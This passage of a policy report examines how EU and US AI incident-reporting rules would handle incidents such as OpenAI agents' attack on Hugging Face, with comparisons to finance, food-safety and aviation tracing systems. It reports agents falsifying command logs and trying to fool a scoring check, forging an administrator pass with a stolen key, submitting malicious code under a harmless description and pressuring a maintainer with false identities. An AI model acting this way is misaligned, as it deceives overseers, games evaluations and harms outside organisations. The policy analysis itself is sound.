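A full report on the Hugging Face attack could reveal how the behaviour spread. OpenAI had the necessary records, and the Code requires reports to include the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. The first report could not have contained much of this, since OpenAI published its account only on 26 August. Hugging Face had its own evidence, but the AI Act did not oblige it to report an attack by another company's model.

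### A report that may not have been required

OpenAI has also filed a report about the agents that exchanged messages on public wikis. Hennis writes that the Commission confirmed the filing in September but did not disclose when it received the report or which article the report was filed under. The episode does not obviously meet the Act's definition, since filling a dormant wiki with messages is much less severe than serious harm to property.

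A company might report such a case because a narrow reading of the law would look bad later. The Code also weakens one reason not to report by stating that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis thinks this helps explain OpenAI's decision, although OpenAI may have had other reasons. It had just acknowledged that it needed to disclose more, and it was under close scrutiny because of Hugging Face. A developer without that scrutiny would have had less reason to report voluntarily.

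The wiki messages were public, so someone could have found them without a report. Hennis notes that the Code lists public forums among the places a signatory may monitor for signs of how its models behave. This monitoring is optional, and it would not have revealed the board inside OpenAI's package store.

### What the AI Office can request and compare

The AI Office can obtain more information than a company includes in its first report. Under Articles 91 and 92, it can demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Providers that refuse risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The AI Office could, for example, ask a developer which model was used to train another, or request transcripts related to an incident.

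The Omnibus gave it further powers over AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and over systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. In these cases it can inspect offices, copy records, require explanations and order a company to keep data. An early order to keep data could save the logs that connect one company's agent to another's. The order would not apply to company B if B had bought its agent from someone else. National authorities supervise such users, so a chain across three companies could involve several authorities before anyone had secured the evidence.

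Reports about high-risk systems eventually come together at the Commission. National authorities must immediately notify it of every serious incident. Reports about systems the AI Office supervises go straight to that office, which passes the relevant information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the harm occurred. If two similar hiring tools fail in Spain, the Spanish authority might receive one report while the AI Office sends the other to Ireland, so only the Commission would be sure to have both.

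The AI Office is therefore best placed to match reports, and nothing in the Act prevents it from comparing dates, model versions and causes. But the Act does not require it to look for connections between incidents, and does not specify a common identifier for models or agents that would make those connections easy to find. Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. They can share reports among themselves for enforcement, but companies have no general right to see one another's reports. The AI Office could warn other companies about a faulty update without releasing the underlying reports, but it does not have to.

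Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. The Next Web reported that when the new powers took effect in August, the unit responsible for them had 36 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the research organisation Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Three outside investigators took six days to trace the Hugging Face attack, even though one company held nearly all the records.

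Some reports would be much easier to match. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had each reported their breaches and named Irregular, one official could have noticed the shared contractor by comparing four short reports. The Code requires signatories to name the model and describe the chain of events, but its list of what a report must contain does not mention the company that built the test.

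## American state laws and federal guidance on AI incidents

OpenAI could argue that its unreleased research model fell outside Europe's reporting rules. US state laws make that argument harder because they apply to a model from the moment its developer starts training it. But they require a report only after death, injury or an enormous loss, or after a model has deceived its developer in a way that points to a possible catastrophe.

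California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) came first. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of that act on 27 March 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so only California's was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

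### What developers have to report

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
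- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading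 the control of its developer or user.

Arnold and Llerena write that all three states define critical safety incidents identically. The laws differ more in their procedures. New York's reports will go to the Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*. Illinois developers will report to two authorities, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Both states give developers 72 hours to report, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 24-hour limit appears in Wikiwand's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* for New York and in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency* for the Illinois bill.

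| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours | 24 hours |
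| Contents | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | The same four items | Little more than a date and a brief summary |
| Publication | Anonymised, combined yearly report from 2027 | Yearly reports from 2028 | First yearly report due 1 January 2029 |

New York's 72-hour reporting period may also start sooner than California's 15-day period. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes a "reasonable belief" standard in New York, so a developer can't wait until it is certain that an incident occurred. New York's law covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's law has no such limit.

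California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the statute does not mention sharing them with other developers. The state's yearly report must combine the incidents and remove names, so a reader might learn that California had received four reports without learning that the same contractor had built the tests involved in all of them.

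The fine for failing to report is at most $1 million, and it applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Illinois has partly addressed this by requiring independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor might find an incident that the developer had not reported.

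### Did the Hugging Face attack qualify?

Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack under this definition. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. That category requires a report only if the incident meets all of its several conditions. The accounts that OpenAI and the outside investigators published on 26 August answer some of the questions Arnold and Llerena had to leave open.

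In July it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena suggested that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve their tasks. The investigators later found that some agents had falsified the records of their commands and that hundreds had tried to fool a check on how they obtained their flags, which is deception in any ordinary sense.

Whether it was meant to subvert OpenAI's "controls or monitoring" is harder to decide. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and the particular check they feared apparently did not exist. They could not have defeated that check, but "to subvert" can describe an aim as well as a result, and if it describes an aim, a failed attempt would be enough.

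A clearer example of agents deceiving their own developer came on 19 July, when agents used a stolen key to forge an administrator's pass to OpenAI's package store. A real OpenAI control accepted the forged pass. But those agents ran on a different model and did not attack Hugging Face, so OpenAI could treat this as a separate incident. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent gave the company a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description. This was also deceptive, but it does not count because the agent deceived Hugging Face, not its own developer.

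The condition about evaluations is probably met. Arnold and Llerena argued that OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on a set task and did not intend to elicit an attack on a real company. The later accounts support their argument, since the ExploitGym tasks did not call for false records.

Arnold and Llerena thought the catastrophic-risk condition would be the hardest to satisfy, and it still is. About 700 agents took part in an unsupervised cyberattack after escaping their developer's control, which matches two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition. Staff had also received warnings and let the tests continue. But the agents were looking for clues about a test score, and most of their actions failed, which is far from causing 50 casualties or a billion-dollar loss.

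The statute also gives no baseline for "increased". If the baseline is what OpenAI believed about its models on 6 July, the attack revealed a good deal of new risk. If the baseline is earlier models, almost any capable new model increases the risk somewhat, and someone would have to decide how much is material. A cautious developer would have reported the attack, but there was a respectable legal argument for not reporting it.

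If the attack did qualify, the 15 days would have run out on 4 August at the earliest, counting from the day OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack. The evidence of tampered records became public 22 days later. OpenAI could have argued that by 20 July it had discovered an attack but not a critical safety incident, because it did not yet know whether its agents had deceived it. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce this kind of information, so a law should not require a company to have it before the duty to report begins.

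Even a prompt report could have left out nearly everything that revealed how the behaviour spread. OpenAI would have had to give the date, its reasons for reporting and a short description, and to say that the models were in internal use. It could have complied without mentioning the message board, the warnings in May and June, or the models involved. SB 53 allows a developer to amend its report when it learns more, but does not require it to. The law also does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to demand further documents, a power the EU's AI Office has.

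Members of the public can also file reports in California, so Hugging Face could have filed one. But it would have had to explain why the incident qualified, and it could not see whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The state must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

California may have a better chance of learning about unreleased models from another part of SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. This applies even if no incident has occurred, but only if the developer has made an assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that without minimum requirements, companies have an incentive to assess less rigorously or not at all. They also criticise limits on what some states can do with this information, which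 could prevent an Illinois agency from sharing it with federal officials who need it.

### Traits and behaviours that pass between companies

The deception category could cover some inherited traits. If a student model learned to falsify records by training on its teacher's unrelated text, and then did so to deceive its developer's monitors, the developer might have to report it. The report would not have to name the teacher. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. That report must cover things such as the model's languages and intended uses, but it does not have to disclose the model's lineage.

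Many other inherited traits would never qualify. The hiring tool's bias against older applicants, for example, involves no deception of the developer. A small student model may not even count as a frontier model, because SB 53 counts the computing power used to train and modify the model itself and does not mention the computing power used to train its teacher. A student trained with little computing power could therefore stay below the threshold even if its teacher was far above it. California encourages reports about such models but does not require them.

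The exception for evaluations also matters here. A developer that suspected a student model of falsifying records would probably test it by giving it opportunities to do so. If the model took them, the developer would not have to report it, because the deception occurred in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exception is reasonable because developers might run fewer such tests if they had to report each deception they elicited. But the state would then learn of the trait only if it appeared later, outside the tests.

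Behaviour that spreads among different companies' agents fits the definition even less well, because the definition requires a model to deceive its own developer. In the three-company example, an agent that hid the copied instruction from company B would be deceiving a customer. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a similar case from the UK AI Security Institute's July test. An agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent's behaviour was plainly deceptive, but its target was an outsider rather than its developer.

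The breaches in Irregular's tests would probably not have qualified either, because the developers' accounts describe models attacking real companies that they treated as simulated, not trying to deceive their developers. So California might have received no reports from four competitors whose tests shared a contractor.

SB 53 does not explain how to count losses spread over many companies. Its threshold is more than $1 billion in losses from a "single incident". If a copied instruction cost 400 companies $3 million each, a state could treat the whole chain as one incident costing $1.2 billion, or as 400 incidents, each far below the threshold. In either case, the 400 companies would have no duty to report, because only frontier developers do, and the model's developer might not know about most of the losses.

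### The federal practices on control incidents

On 16 October 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices with a much wider definition. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" (SI) because a recent executive order told federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

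National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards can be explicit or implicit, and are meant to limit the agents' task or keep people in charge. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

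Neither definition requires injury, financial loss or deception. The Hugging Face attack easily fits the definition of a control incident, and the breaches in Irregular's tests probably do too. The practices also focus on the period before release, which European law covers least. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying they are intended for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly before release and with reduced safeguards.

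After an incident, the developer should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, even if those systems were only a route to another target. It should share timelines and transcripts with incident responders at those organisations. It should also share lessons with other model developers, testing companies and infrastructure providers, which would let a contractor such as Irregular warn its other clients.

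The developer should then file any legally required reports, including cybersecurity reports to CISA, and voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agents did without permission and why. Where appropriate, the developer should also tell the public as early as feasible.

Two steps in the advice on evidence bear directly on contagion. The first is to look for similar agents that took part in the incident or failed in the same way. The second is to have people verify the main facts and to cross-check the analysis with a model from a different family than the one involved. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

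All of this is voluntary. Slides from a NIST workshop in May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish between incident reporting, which is a formal notification to a designated authority, and information sharing, which is an ongoing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others. The October practices fall under information sharing, apart from their reminder to obey existing law.

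Developers' recent record suggests that voluntary notice can be slow. According to a TechRadar article by a security company's co-founder, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the company's agents breached a system there, and a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Still, the practices are expected to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, according to National Law Review, so ignoring them could be used against a developer in a lawsuit.

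### When nobody knows the cause yet

The agencies count an action as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. This excludes actions that result from prompt injection or from a backdoor deliberately planted in a model. Classifying an action therefore requires knowing where the behaviour began, which investigators may not learn until the end of their work in a case of contagion.

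Suppose company C's agent deletes customers' files after reading a message from another company's agent. The same damage could fall on either side of the definition:

| What investigators eventually find | Is it a control incident? |
|---|---|
| A person wrote the message to hijack agents | No, because an adversary directed the action |
| The other company's agent made the message up unprompted | Yes for the agent that wrote it, unclear for C's agent |
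| The message was harmless and C's agent acted on its own | Yes |
| Someone planted a backdoor in C's model on purpose | No |
| C's model acquired the habit accidentally from its teacher | Probably yes |

The unclear case matters most for contagion. C's agent followed an instruction, but the instruction came from an agent that was neither C's operator nor obviously an adversary. If three more companies passed the message along, each would face the same question without the records to answer it.

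Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports a related objection from a commentary sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust. According to the commentary, an agent's intent is often unknown when an incident occurs, but investigators do have its identity, its permissions and a log of its actions, and could sort incidents by those facts on the first day. TechRadar's article also treats the exclusion as a blind spot.

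One reason to separate the two kinds of event, as Eurasia Review points out, is that different causes may require different investigations even when the results look similar. An operator dealing with prompt injection needs to find the attacker's text and warn others about it. If an agent exceeded its task unprompted, investigators need to examine its training. Even if the definition excludes a prompt-injection attack, the attack may still require a cybersecurity report to CISA.

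The distinction is therefore useful once an investigation has established the cause, but risky before then. A company that assumes an attacker was responsible may never check its other agents for the same behaviour, and one that assumes there was no attacker may not warn anyone about an infected message. Because the practices are voluntary, a company can share what it knows before it has settled the cause, but it is not required to.

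NIST is considering dividing its main guidance on incident response in the same way, with one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants in NIST's May workshop asked for common formats for incident reports and stressed the value of detailed records of models, data sources, agents and outside suppliers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Such records would help investigators with both kinds of incident.

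### Subpoenas and inquiries

Officials can also ask companies for records directly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can compel companies to produce documents, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Earlier that month, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

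These powers can obtain much more information than a short report to a state provides. An investigator could demand transcripts, internal messages and training records, and the FTC could compare several developers' answers and notice a shared supplier. But the FTC would be looking for violations of the laws it enforces, so it would have no particular reason to trace how a behaviour spread. It also generally keeps what it collects confidential.

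An inquiry usually starts after someone has noticed a problem. No agency could have asked Anthropic about the January breach before August, because Anthropic itself did not know about it. By the time a subpoena arrives, a company that only passed a message along may have deleted its logs. Inquiries are therefore useful for learning more about a known incident, but they are a poor way to discover that several small ones are connected.

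Reports from employees can prompt officials to make inquiries. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. An employee who reported a smaller failure spreading between companies would have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

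The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. Both California and New York can accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of their own, but California can do so only if the federal rules are substantially equivalent to its own or stricter.

### The case for a high threshold

The states had reasons for setting the threshold so high. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and that incident reports may contain information that could threaten public safety if disclosed. An agency that collects detailed accounts of how AI agents broke into real systems also becomes a target for attackers.

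The volume of reports is a more serious concern. Models cheat on difficult tests often enough that a rule requiring developers to report every attempt would be useless. If ten developers each ran a million tests a year and models cheated in 1% of them, the state would receive 100,000 reports. The few that mattered would be hard to find, and officials could miss a spreading behaviour as easily as if nothing had been reported.

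Reporting also takes time from the people trying to stop an incident. And if finding a problem creates a duty to report it, a company may prefer not to look for problems. Anthropic found its first three incidents by voluntarily reviewing 141,006 test runs.

These arguments justify having a threshold, but not necessarily this one. In those 141,006 runs, Claude attacked real organisations six times. At that rate, ten developers each running a million tests a year would produce about 425 such attacks, which a state agency could manage. Arnold and Llerena add that the current reports are so brief that the states could require them for many more events without adding much work. Reports detailed enough to trace a cause would take more work, so a developer could reasonably ask for more time to provide that detail.

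## How finance, food safety and aviation trace failures across organisations

Stock markets, food suppliers and airlines have all had failures that no single organisation could trace. Regulators responded by building systems to combine records from different organisations. Most of these systems are old enough to show how long they take to build, what they cost and which records matter most.

### The flash crash of 2010

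On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes. At 2:42 pm the Dow Jones index was 3.9% below the previous day's close. Five minutes later it was down 9.2%, and it then regained most of that five-minute loss in about a minute and a half. One share that had opened above $40 sold for a penny. Schapiro (2010), chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, gave Congress these figures five days later in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, but could not yet point to a single cause.

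Part of what she described looks like a cascade. Many investors had left standing instructions to sell a share if its price fell to a set level. As prices fell, these instructions became orders to sell at any price. Some professional traders had stopped buying, so the programs, following their instructions, sold at placeholder bids of a penny, which traders had posted without expecting anyone to accept them.

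Reconstructing those minutes took months. Investors made more than 17 million share trades between 2 and 3 pm alone. More than 100 SEC staff worked on the case, according to City AM's *SEC continues to hunt for 6 May flash crash cause*. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published preliminary findings on 18 May and their main findings on 30 September, as the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records.

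US regulators concluded that one trader had set off the flash crash of 6 May 2010 with an automated order to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If volume rose from 20,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, the program's sales in the next minute would rise from 1,800 to 5,400, even if the extra volume came from traders reacting to its own sales. In 2015, US authorities also accused a trader in London of contributing to the crash by placing fake orders.

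The regulators had plenty of data, but they lacked a complete record of the order books, the lists of outstanding offers to buy and sell at each moment. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) explains why its staff could not rebuild them:

- Each exchange or industry body had its own records in its own format.
- A separate system for requesting brokers' records gave the date of each trade but not the time. Reconstructing one day's trading in one share could take hundreds of requests.
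- The same customer could appear under different names at different brokers.
- If one firm reported sending an order and another did not report receiving it, neither had to correct the mismatch.

Someone investigating contagion among AI systems would have the same trouble if one company's logs showed that its agent had sent a message but the recipient's logs had no record of it.

### The consolidated audit trail

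The SEC's consolidated audit trail is a database of every order, change, cancellation and trade in US shares and share options. Firms keep their own order numbers, and the database links them in what the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls a "daisy chain". If a broker's order 17 becomes order 902 at an exchange, both firms report the handover, and the database joins the two records into one history.

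The SEC proposed the system on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan to implement it in 2016. By 2019 the project was so late that the SEC proposed that if the exchanges missed further deadlines, they could recover less of the cost from brokers. The exchanges reported that the system was complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

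The database also cost far more to run than forecast, mainly because it had to process more than ten times as much data as planned. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the 2025 budget was more than $248 million. The 2016 plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the database received 154 trillion in 2024. These figures imply a cost of roughly $1.60 per million records, down from $3.80 in the original forecast. Cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million.

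Exchanges and brokers have also fought over who should pay for the database. In July 2025 a federal court struck down the funding arrangement, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The SEC (2026) proposed on 20 November to take direct control of the database and fund it with money from Congress. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the SEC blamed part of the trouble on management by 29 owners. An AI incident database run jointly by competing developers could have the same problem.

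The best evidence that the audit trail works comes from fraud cases. Better Markets (2026), an advocacy group that wants to keep the audit trail, describes three. In one, a man moved share prices by placing orders he intended to cancel, sometimes through accounts at different brokers or in other people's names. SEC staff used the audit trail to uncover the scheme. Better Markets argues that the SEC could not have found such misconduct without it, but the SEC says in its announcements only that its staff used the data.

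None of these cases tested whether regulators could now reconstruct a market-wide crash quickly. The database would speed up much of the work, but despite its high cost it covers only shares and options. Futures fall under another regulator, so the database would still omit the futures order that regulators blamed for the crash of 2010.

The database does protect privacy while still allowing tracing. The SEC removed names, addresses and years of birth from it, but a code still links one customer's orders at different brokers. Officials who need the customer's name must ask the broker. A body that collects confidential AI reports could likewise give each company a permanent code. Readers could then follow a failure from one company to the next without being told the companies' names, although they might guess them because there are so few frontier developers.

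Agents' messages would be harder to collect than share orders, which have a few fixed fields and pass through firms that the SEC already regulates. The messages are free text, may contain a customer's private correspondence and may pass between machines that no regulator supervises. The audit trail also shows only where an order went. An investigator of contagion would need to know whether a message changed what the receiving agent did, and even a complete record of deliveries would not show that.

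### A loss that passes through three banks

Regulators can also learn more by combining banks' records when the banks lend to one another. Suppose three banks have the following balance sheets, in millions of euros. Capital is what would remain for a bank's owners after the bank paid its debts, so losses reduce capital first.

| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to businesses and households | 100 | 70 | 80 |
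| Loans to another bank | 0 | 30, to A | 20, to B |
| Deposits | 65 | 70 | 92 |
| Debt to another bank | 30, to B | 20, to C | 0 |
| Capital | 5 | 10 | 8 |

Some of A's borrowers go bankrupt and A loses €20 million. Its capital covers €5 million. Depositors have first claim on A's remaining assets, so B bears the other €15 million and recovers only half of its loan to A. B's capital covers €10 million of its loss, and C bears the last €5 million. A and B have failed, while C survives with €3 million of capital.

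A regulator with only C's balance sheet would have seen a sound bank with a modest loan to B, and no mention of A, where the trouble began. B's balance sheet would have shown a loan to A worth three times B's capital, which is a warning sign, but not the state of A's borrowers. A's would have shown the original loss but not how much B and C could absorb.

With all three, the regulator could have worked out the danger in advance. A loss at A of more than €5 million reaches B, one of more than €15 million reaches C, and one of more than €23 million ruins all three banks. In a real system with hundreds of banks, the regulator would also need to know who had lent to whom, because many different networks could produce the same totals.

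The same damage could have come from a common cause. Suppose the banks had not lent to one another but had all bought the same bad bond, and lost €5 million, €10 million and €5 million on it. They would have been left with the same capital as in the first case. Giving A €15 million in time would have protected B and C from losses on loans to one another, but not from losses on the bond. A regulator that collected only the size of each bank's loss could not have told the two cases apart.

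A financial loss shrinks as each bank's capital absorbs part of it, but a copied instruction can reach a thousand AI agents without weakening, so calculations of how losses spread between banks do not apply to AI. A regulator would still need the same kind of map in both cases, showing which banks or agents are connected and what they all depend on.

### DORA's registers of suppliers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires a map of financial companies' technology suppliers. EU lawmakers were worried that thousands of banks, insurers and investment firms relied on a few technology companies, and no authority had a full list of who relied on whom. They were not responding to any single disaster. In July 2024, before the rules applied, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows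 computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Banks were among the businesses affected.

DORA requires financial companies to report major technology incidents. A company must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours and a final one within another month. In the first notice, the company must state whether the problem came from a supplier or another financial company, if it knows.

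If a company has two or more smaller incidents within six months that appear to share a root cause, it must also consider whether together they amount to a major one, but it counts only its own incidents. National authorities pass the reports to EU supervisors. Unlike the AI Office, these supervisors must assess whether an incident matters to other countries and warn them if it does.

Each company must also keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers, including important subcontractors. Standard identification codes prevent one supplier from appearing under several names, as customers did in the data SEC staff examined after the flash crash.

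In a voluntary trial in 2024 with about 1,000 companies, only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data-quality checks. Half of the others failed fewer than five, so many of the errors were probably easy to correct. By November 2025 the EU supervisors had used the registers to name 19 critical suppliers, which they now oversee directly. These include Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. This is good evidence that registers can reveal when many companies depend on the same supplier. There has been less time to find out whether the incident reports help stop failures from spreading.

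A similar register for AI developers would have listed Irregular as a testing contractor for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. When one developer found a breach, a regulator could have called the other three the same day. But a contract register has gaps that matter more in AI. A bank may list a cloud company without knowing which version of which model the service uses. A developer that downloads a free model may have no contract to list, and one that trains on the answers of a competitor's model without permission has none.

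### PulseNet and the search for one source

Between November 1992 and February 1993, hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain caused an outbreak of a dangerous strain of *E. coli* in four western US states. Laboratories confirmed more than 500 infections, and four people died. A child in California died in late December, but officials did not recognise the outbreak until January, after a cluster of cases in Washington State.

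Each hospital saw a few sick people, and food poisoning is common. Officials had no quick way to tell whether patients in different states had the same strain. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) eventually matched bacteria from patients to bacteria from the meat by comparing patterns in their DNA. In 1996 the CDC and public health laboratories set up PulseNet, a network whose members test bacteria by the same method and send the results to a shared database.

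At first the laboratories cut the DNA into pieces and compared the bands they formed. In 2019 PulseNet switched to whole-genome sequencing, which reads nearly all of the DNA. Bacteria from one contaminated source usually have almost identical genomes, because they have had little time to change. For *Salmonella*, a typical sign of an outbreak is three or more cases within 60 days whose genomes differ in at most ten genes, including at least two cases that differ in five or fewer.

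A match suggests that the patients have a common source, but it does not identify the food. Investigators still have to ask patients what they ate, trace deliveries and test products. Sometimes contaminated food is found before anyone has linked it to illnesses. In 2015, South Carolina officials found *Listeria* in Blue Bell ice cream during routine sampling. The bacteria matched those from patients in a Kansas hospital, and investigators then used the database to help connect the company's products with illnesses in other states going back to 2010.

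Sequencing seems to have helped investigators trace many more outbreaks. When US agencies began to sequence all *Listeria* samples in 2013, the number of outbreaks they traced to a food rose from two in the year before to five in the first year and nine in the second, according to Jackson and colleagues (2016). Scharff and colleagues (2016) evaluated the economics of PulseNet's earlier method and estimated that the network prevented about 276,000 illnesses a year by leading companies to improve their processes, and about 20,000 more through better recalls. The network cost public health agencies only $7.3 million a year. The estimates depend on a statistical model, but they suggest that most of the benefit came from companies that expected investigators to trace outbreaks back to them.

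With PulseNet, it typically takes three to four weeks from when a person falls ill until a laboratory confirms that the case is part of an outbreak. AI agents can pass on a failure within minutes, so a similar system for AI would usually identify the source after the first wave of failures.

### What would be the genome of a model failure?

A genome is useful for tracing bacteria because they carry it wherever they go, it changes slowly, and unrelated strains rarely have the same one. An authority that compares every pair among 50 unrelated failure reports makes 1,225 comparisons. It will find about 245 false matches if two unrelated failures look alike one time in five, but probably none if they look alike one time in 10,000.

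Nothing in an AI failure has all of these properties. The nearest equivalents each suit a different route:

| Possible marker | What a match would suggest | Where it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A hash of the model's weights (a short code calculated from the file) | Both companies used exactly the same model | Any fine-tuning produces a completely different code |
| Answers to a standard set of questions | One model may derive from the other | Unrelated models often agree |
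| Wording of an instruction or an invented fact | One agent's text reached the other | Agents reword what they pass on |
| A stolen credential or copied file | Both agents had access to the same material | Many failures leave no such trace |
| A sequence of actions | The agents used the same method | Agents can invent a method independently |

The hash is the easiest marker to report, but it identifies only the model, which is a possible source of the failure in the same way that a shared supermarket is a possible source of an outbreak. The wording of a message is more like a pathogen's genome because it can show both a common origin and how the message changed as it spread. Wording would have been a good marker for tracing the AI Village's imaginary list of 93 people.

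When a student model acquires a trait from numbers unrelated to that trait, there may be no readable trace for investigators to compare, so they would have to rely on tests of model lineage. Unlike PulseNet, which compares the organism that made people ill, these tests compare whole models, so a close match does not show that a particular failure passed between them.

PulseNet also depends on laboratories keeping samples. Many clinics now use rapid tests that identify an infection without growing the bacteria, which leaves nothing to sequence unless someone makes a separate culture. A company creates the same problem if it records only that its agent failed and deletes the transcript. Investigators could then receive many reports quickly and still be unable to match one failure to another.

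### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching an airport near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

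The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, responded in 1975 with a confidential programme for reporting such events, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA asked the space agency NASA to run it. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, the system has since received more than two million reports and revealed hazards that other sources did not.

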